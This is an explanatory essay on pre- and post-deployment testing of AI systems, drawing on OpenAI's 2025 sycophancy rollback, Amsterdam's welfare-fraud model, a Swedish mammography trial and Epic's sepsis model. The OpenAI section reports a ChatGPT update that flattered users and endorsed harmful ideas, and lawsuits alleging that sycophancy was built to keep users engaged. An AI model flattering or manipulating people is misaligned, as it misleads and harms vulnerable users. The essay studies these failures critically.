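Enormous exposure makes even a tiny error rate matter in the expected-harm formula, but it also makes rare harms common enough to count. But the program that counts them has to read private conversations and will misjudge some, and a short test will miss any harm that takes months to develop.

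### The rollback

After a small test, OpenAI began releasing the update to everyone on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they dealt with much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, taking around 24 hours to avoid causing new faults. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, so people who noticed the change had no explanation.

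There is a good argument that staged release worked as intended here. OpenAI detected a fault that all its tests had missed, reduced it within about three days of the first release and removed it within about five. By the end of that week it had published an unusually frank explanation, which Willison compared to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI also argues that no set of evaluations will catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems, as it did in April.

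But the A/B test did not reveal the problem, and a longer test with the same measures would probably have missed it too. The problem was found only after the update reached the whole user base. Comparing the update to an outage also slightly understates the harm, because an outage ends when the service comes back. Someone who quit a job or broke with a relative that weekend because ChatGPT praised the idea would still face the consequences after the rollback.

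OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed, and perhaps could not have. In a different context, it has since accepted that later fixes don't undo the worst harms. Responding to a lawsuit that describes a teenager's suicide, the company listed its protections for minors and conceded that pointing to them "will not bring a child back", according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026).

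A rollback also brings back any flaws in the version it restores. OpenAI had launched the earlier GPT-4o without a deployment test for sycophancy too. The company called that version more balanced than the one it had just withdrawn.

### What OpenAI changed, and its estimates of distress

In May 2025 OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block future launches, even if the A/B results looked good. It planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In some cases, interested users would be able to try a model and comment on it in an opt-in "alpha" phase before release. OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a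 primary focus. This change in use had raised the stakes of errors, and OpenAI's tests had not kept up with it.

The clearest evidence of a change in testing dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians on how the model should respond to people in distress. It also estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied that number by OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania to get 560,000 people. The table gives the same calculation for the other two groups in OpenAI's estimates. It also shows the share of replies that met OpenAI's standard in its automated tests of the old and new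 versions of GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model.

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | August version's score | October version's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

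The groups overlap, so their totals cannot be added together. The estimates also do not show how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of these users would presumably have been in distress anyway, and the estimates do not separate those the chatbot helped from those it made worse.

The numbers are uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector found all 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of everyone else, it would produce about 800,000 false alarms, so most of the people it flagged would not have these signs. The rate also depends on whether a company counts people or messages. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages, so counting errors per message gives a more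 reassuring figure.

On the automated mental-health test, the share of replies that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of nearly 90%. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable replies. These figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different conversations and the clinicians used a different baseline, but the automated test probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was almost bound to score poorly. The company also used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' judgement is better evidence, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

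OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version launched, more than three months after the rollback. The company ran them on that version afterwards and has since said that both subjects will be part of its standard safety testing for future models. It does not give a minimum score for release, so it is hard to tell whether the tests can block a release or, like the deception tests before April, are mainly a way to track progress. The two October documents don't show whether the alpha phase went ahead or whether poor behaviour has stopped a launch.

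The October version also did slightly worse on some other tests. For example, its hallucination rate on a quiz of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Even this small change is a reason to repeat all the tests after fixing one behaviour, especially since OpenAI blamed the April failure on a combination of changes.

OpenAI has also begun to treat conversations differently according to their stakes. When a sensitive conversation starts on another model, ChatGPT can move it to a safer one. This is a sensible use of an unreliable detector, because a false alarm only means that a different model answers, which does the user little harm, so OpenAI can accept switching too often. Switching doesn't help people whose distress the detector misses. *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases in which OpenAI's filters underestimated how serious some content was and failed to block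 it. OpenAI was also trying to keep its safeguards working in long conversations, where an evaluation of single replies would miss failures. In October it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a set of long conversations chosen for their difficulty.

### What the lawsuits allege

By then the dispute over whether OpenAI had tested enough was heading to court. Fortune (2025) reported that seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 claimed ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions, even when they had no history of mental illness. Soon afterwards, 42 state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, wrote to the main AI companies demanding stronger safeguards and more rigorous testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar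 IPO Filing* reports that 42 states subpoenaed the company in June 2026, seeking details on subjects including sycophancy and user engagement.

Florida sued OpenAI the same month. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's sycophancy to keep people talking, because longer conversations bring in training data and paid subscriptions. One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school. After weeks of encouragement from ChatGPT, he came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

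Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that GPT-4o's replies had become too supportive, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a private suit, uses the same words and alleges that Altman overruled his safety team when GPT-4o first came out and compressed months of safety testing into a week.

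Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulates users to build dependency. Texas later filed its own suit, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

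These are allegations, and the April rollback supports them only in part. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests it did not want the model to be that sycophantic. But it had rewarded the model for pleasing users and released it because users were pleased, so the states can reasonably argue that its methods favoured agreeable models, whether or not anyone intended that. The suits also cover much more than this update, which was live for less than a week. Florida's examples include a killing in February 2026, ten months after the rollback.

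OpenAI told the eight states that no system can be perfect and that it had built protections for young people that many rival products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company introduced separate features for teenagers in August, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for things like learning and productivity. Both figures may well be accurate, but they have the same weakness as the approval scores. The average could be under 15 minutes even if a small number of teenagers talk to the chatbot for hours, and those teenagers are the most likely to come to harm.

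In a separate private case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports.

The eight states want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some of their demands would also restrict the development of self-improving models unless developers can show that the models are aligned with human values.

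## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, tested and abandoned

In 2023, Amsterdam's city government tried a welfare-fraud model called Smart Check on about 1,600 live welfare applications. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and never put it into regular use. OpenAI, by contrast, found the fault in its update only after releasing it to all users.

Smart Check was meant to choose which applications for social assistance to investigate. At the time, caseworkers sent suspicious applications to the city's investigators. The city began designing the model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw followed the project with the city's cooperation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment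 To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the MIT Technology Review article.

### What a wrong flag costs

The model's flags led to human review, not automatic rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. But investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, which can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

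Missing an error can also hurt applicants, because people who receive too much must pay it back, and some end up in debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. An accurate model could therefore have helped the people it flagged, but wrong flags would have harmed applicants who had little money to live on during a delay.

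Dutch officials also wanted to avoid repeating a recent disaster. The national government had used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefits and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

People had reviewed those cases too. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article in a Dutch law journal, describes how the benefits office's risk model passed high-scoring claims to staff, who knew that a claim was high-risk but not why. Some later told auditors that they may have searched the paperwork extra carefully to confirm the score. A human check does little to limit the harm from a wrong flag if the flag influences the person checking. Amsterdam tried to prevent this with training and a six-question checklist covering matters such as the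 applicant's income and whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem.

### Building the model and testing it offline

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets people see how much each input contributed to a score. The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

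The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often, the model could learn to do the same. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the labels were partly subjective and that more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, although caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients.

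The first test on newer cases was close to silent mode. The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
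| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. The results differ because the measures have different denominators. Based on the percentages, about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants did not need investigating, and the model flagged 137 of them, a false positive rate of 137/530, or about 26%. About 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not need investigating, and the model flagged 177 of them, a rate of 177/403, or about 44%.

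No adjustment could make all four measures equal here. Suppose the model caught half of the applications that needed investigating in each group, and wrongly flagged 30% of the others. Its false positive rates would be identical, but 40% of its flags on Dutch applicants would be wrong, against 29% for non-Dutch applicants, because fewer Dutch applications needed investigating in the first place. (That difference could itself reflect biased labelling.)

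The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, reasoning that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally per head. By that measure, the original model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, nearly twice as likely to flag people with a non-Western nationality wrongly as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

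The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting, and what the reviewers thought

To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, it did the reverse. The retrained model associated inputs common among non-Western applicants less strongly with error, and its false positive shares for the two groups were almost the same. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

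As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in false discovery rates. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew too. The city did not look for the disparity for parents because its bias analysis didn't cover whether applicants had children.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, objected. In response, the team dropped age and some other inputs, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether. It argued that scoring everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

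The council's concern about the numbers was reasonable. If 3% of applications were fraudulent, the 1,582 in the later pilot would have included about 47 fraudulent ones. The model flagged 408, so even if it had caught every fraudulent application, nearly nine in ten flagged applicants would not have committed fraud. Not all of those flags would have been wrong, because the city was also looking for honest mistakes.

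Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. The city went ahead, and city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

### The live pilot

The pilot ran from April to August 2023. Çapkurt notes that applicants could refuse to have their data scored, but nobody did. This is weak evidence of consent, since someone asking for money may worry that refusing looks suspicious. The model flagged 408 applications, 26% of the total.

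The bias was now the reverse of the original model's and matched that of the caseworkers. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Sources disagree about whether Smart Check found errors better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that a flagged application deserved one barely changed. On its openresearch.amsterdam project page, the city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The comparison was weak because, according to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's.

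Lighthouse suspects the threshold for flagging applicants was too low. When more than half of a model's training cases deserved investigation, the model will tend to overestimate how many ordinary applicants do. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags, but Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain.

The journalists' figures also have limits. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it believes this arrangement was a first. Officials could not exactly reproduce all of the city's earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

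### How much can a small pilot show about fairness?

Chance can produce large differences between small groups. If a model flags 20 people in a group of 100, the 95% margin of error on that 20% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. When two such groups are compared, the margin on the difference is about 11 points. A model that flagged 20% of one group and 30% of the other might be treating them identically.

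Amsterdam's pilot was larger, but perhaps still too small to show whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women (both assumptions are invented). A 22% gap between women and men would then mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men, or 14.2% and 11.6%. That 2.6-point difference is within the margin of error of 3.3 points, so it could be due to chance. Lighthouse calls the gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants substantial, and that finding may be more reliable.

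A team that checks many groups should also expect some to appear unfairly treated by chance. The city supplied results for eight characteristics, including three age cut-offs and two kinds of parenthood. If eight independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfectly fair model would produce at least one about a third of the time. These characteristics overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The group in De Zwart's example, migrant women in a single postcode, would be far too small to check.

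Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to continue it for about 12 more months. Under the same assumptions, the pilot would have needed around 5,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between men and women, roughly the number it would have reached by then. But at the same error rate, the extension would also have wrongly flagged nearly 500 more people.

The city could have gathered much of this evidence without investigating anyone. The team in Toronto ran a second silent trial after retraining its kidney model. Amsterdam could likewise have scored new applications silently while caseworkers carried on as before. It could also have had experts review the flags without consequences, as it had done with the original model. This would have provided the missing comparison with caseworkers as well. It would not have shown how staff react to a flag, which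 is a good reason to run a live pilot, but that pilot should have been smaller and come after the silent trial.

### A condition that no model could meet

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city's formal reason was only that it could not exclude bias "with certainty". The council accepted his decision the following April.

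Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission that had reviewed the project, objects that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. She is right about the wording, because no model can meet a requirement of certainty, however long the test. The city could have set a limit in advance, for example that no large group should be wrongly flagged more than 1.2 times as often as another, and worked out how many applications it needed to check that. It might still have stopped the project, since Smart Check had not clearly outperformed the caseworkers and a model with no clear benefit hardly justifies any added risk.

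Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for American prisons and probation services, sets checks that a product can pass to reach wider use. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the release of its tool for transcribing and summarising officers' meetings with the people they supervise. One or two officers start with at most 20 meetings a week, and Recidiviz staff read every output. The cap then rises to 50 and to 200 a week, at which point staff read 10% of the outputs and anything flagged as faulty. After that there is no cap, but staff still read a sample.

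Recidiviz grades errors by how they could affect someone. A summary is "bad" if it could lead to the wrong official response, for example by recording that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. A summary that assigns an action item to the wrong person is only "partial". The rates of bad and partial summaries must both stay below limits that tighten at each stage, and a sustained rise in errors sends the tool back a stage. Inagaki gives neither the limits nor any results, so it is hard to judge how demanding these requirements are.

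This approach suits errors that a reviewer can see by comparing one summary with one conversation. The kind of bias Amsterdam feared is visible only in totals across many applications, so low caps make it harder to find. At 20 applications a week, processing the 5,400 in the example above would take more than five years.

### Did the testing work?

One view is that Amsterdam did what a careful city should. It tested the model on past cases, found a bias, tried to correct it, ran a limited pilot and abandoned the model when the results were poor. The childcare algorithm, by contrast, had run for years. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, scored 1,582 applications and cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

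Some people who accept the testing regret that Amsterdam abandoned the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, which she says the council had always maintained, but she doesn't see that as an argument for a second system that might discriminate too.

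De Zwart thinks the pilot should never have happened. He objects to judging people who ask for help by how others behaved in the past, and no bias test could answer that objection. Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* warned in November 2023 that people in the Netherlands still had too little protection from discriminatory risk profiles, and the organisation opposes any use of AI for such decisions. Many benefit recipients also seem to distrust these systems. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, which covers a study that uses Smart Check as an example, reports that even a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of such systems.

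The researcher Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, makes the more practical objection that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened. A silent trial partly addresses this, because a city can count a model's wrong flags before any of them leads to an investigation. It doesn't address the objection of the Participation Council, which told the city a year before the first live application that it opposed the scoring itself. The applicants bore the risk of the pilot, and the council, which represented them, had no power to stop it.

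Bodaar now says the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart has suggested instead using an algorithm to look for people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. It would still process personal data, but the only consequence of a wrong flag might be an unnecessary letter.

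## Breast screening and sepsis alerts: two ways AI entered hospitals

Amsterdam ended its pilot with no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Researchers in southern Sweden avoided that problem when they tested AI in breast screening by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to have their scans read with or without it. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals adopted one company's model for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before any outside researcher had published a test of it. With both systems, a missed case can lead to death, and false alarms lead to needless tests and treatment and take up staff time.

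### Sweden's trial of AI in mammography

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. European guidelines recommend this double reading, and pooled studies suggest that it finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. But many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

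The same version of the software, Transpara, had produced promising results in studies of stored scans, giving its highest score to 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. Those studies couldn't show how seeing the score would affect a radiologist's reading, or how many cancers a radiologist reading alone would miss.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups after her scan. In the control group, two radiologists read the scan without AI. In the AI group, Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious spots. They made every decision about whether to recall a woman for more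 tests. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

The researchers set a checkpoint at 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual rate of about 5. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, a difference that could just about be due to chance. In each group, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

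The limit was loose enough that a detection rate of 3.5 per 1,000 would have passed, although it would have meant about 60 undetected cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group. The check also came late, when the trial had enrolled three-quarters of its eventual participants, but an earlier one would have been unreliable. Among the first 4,000 women in each group, a fall from 5 per 1,000 to 3 would have meant finding 12 cancers instead of 20, which can easily happen by chance. Until the check, the researchers monitored the recall rate, since a drop could have been an early sign of missed cancers.

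The scores directed the radiologists' time to the scans where cancer was most common. At the safety analysis, the 30,464 scans scoring 1 to 7 had yielded six cancers, and the 2,875 scans scoring 10 had yielded 208. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 scans an hour. At that speed, a second reading would take about 610 hours for the low-scoring scans and about 58 hours for the top-scoring ones.

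### The cancers found between screenings

To find out how many cancers the radiologists missed, which detection rates don't measure, the researchers counted interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear scan and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting them meant following every woman for two years, so the final results appeared only in January 2026, almost five years after the trial began.

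Those results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table combines them with detection and workload figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

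| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In exchange for such a reduction, the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a limit called a non-inferiority margin. The AI group's rate was 12% lower than the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target, but the data are still compatible with an increase of about 17 interval cancers in a group this size. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' own caution that the study was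 too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The 76 extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. If all of them would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the rest would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused problems, in which case treatment did those women more harm than good. The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of them with AI and 45 without, though about half of the increase was in the high-grade type, which is more likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because they should find fewer cancers if AI led to earlier detection.

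The trial also covered only one reading centre, one make of scanner and one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on the software too much once they believe it is safe.

The software has changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of stored Norwegian scans, reports that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The MASAI researchers plan to keep their mammograms so they can run new versions on them. Testing on stored mammograms is much cheaper than running another trial but has the usual limits of an offline test.

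### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software used by more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that runs within that software and recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model was appealing because about a third of patients who die in hospital have sepsis, and early antibiotics save lives.

The best-known independent test came three years later. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert level studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays (about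 12%) involved sepsis. In 660 of those, patients received antibiotics promptly anyway, so the model flagged 183 cases of sepsis that clinicians had not treated in time.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, another Michigan researcher, suspects the model's inputs partly reflect doctors' own judgment. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already fear sepsis,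 so a model that uses such data can look accurate without giving them new information. When her team counted only predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports its objection that the researchers had set the alert level too low, which produces more false positives. A lower level does have that effect, but a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds the model already missed. Epic also objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to their own patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*. This objection has some merit, but it is also a good reason for every hospital to test the model before switching it on.

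A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, is better evidence for Epic. It sent sepsis alerts in the emergency department to pharmacists as well as doctors, to get antibiotics to patients sooner. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the director told Siwicki that this worked well enough that MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the alerts on for everyone, and gave much of the credit to the staff's teamwork. A mediocre model may help if someone has the time and the duty to respond to its alerts.

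### When is an alarm worth raising?

No alert level avoids both kinds of error, so a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one miss. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because it is needless if the patient is healthy. Silence has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

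$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a sepsis risk of 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Among 20 patients who each have a 5% chance of sepsis, one has it on average. Raising an alarm for all 20 prevents one miss and produces 19 false alarms, which together do as much harm as the miss would have done. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1%.

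By this measure, whether the Michigan alerts did more good than harm depends on how many cases clinicians would have missed without the model. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each prevented miss as 19, the harm from the 6,128 false alerts was about 6,100. If clinicians would have missed all 843 cases that the model correctly flagged (12% of its alerts), the benefit was about 16,000. But if only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics stood to gain, the benefit falls to about 3,500, and the alerts did more harm than good. This is a rough test, because an alert may also have sped up treatment for some of the others.

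The formula also treats the thousandth false alarm as no worse than the first, but people who hear many false alarms stop responding. An invented example shows how much this alert fatigue can matter. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with sepsis, and can choose between two alert levels:

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 300 | 120 |
| Sepsis cases among them | 40 | 30 |
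| Total cost if staff act on every alert | 450 | 470 |
| Share of alerts staff really act on | 50% | 90% |
| Sepsis cases caught in practice | 20 | 27 |
| Total cost in practice | 700 | 518 |

The sensitive setting adds 180 alerts, of which 10, or 5.6%, are right. That is above the 5% threshold, so the formula favours it, narrowly. Once staff begin to ignore half of the alerts, the strict setting catches more cases and costs less. (The last row assumes that an alert nobody acts on costs nothing.)

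Staff can ignore far more than half of sepsis alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the alerts off.

### The second version

Epic says it began developing a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company replaced its billing-based definition of sepsis with the international consensus definition and switched to a more flexible kind of model, which it trains on each hospital's own records.

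The updated version predicts sepsis clearly better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that used the new version for alerts and ran the old one in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With alerts set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one.

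That alert level was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few. The scores are not probabilities, so a hospital that wants a 5% threshold has to work out from its own data which score corresponds to it. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

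These hospitals acted on the alerts during the study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The consensus definition treats an infection as suspected if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, so a patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them for patient care.

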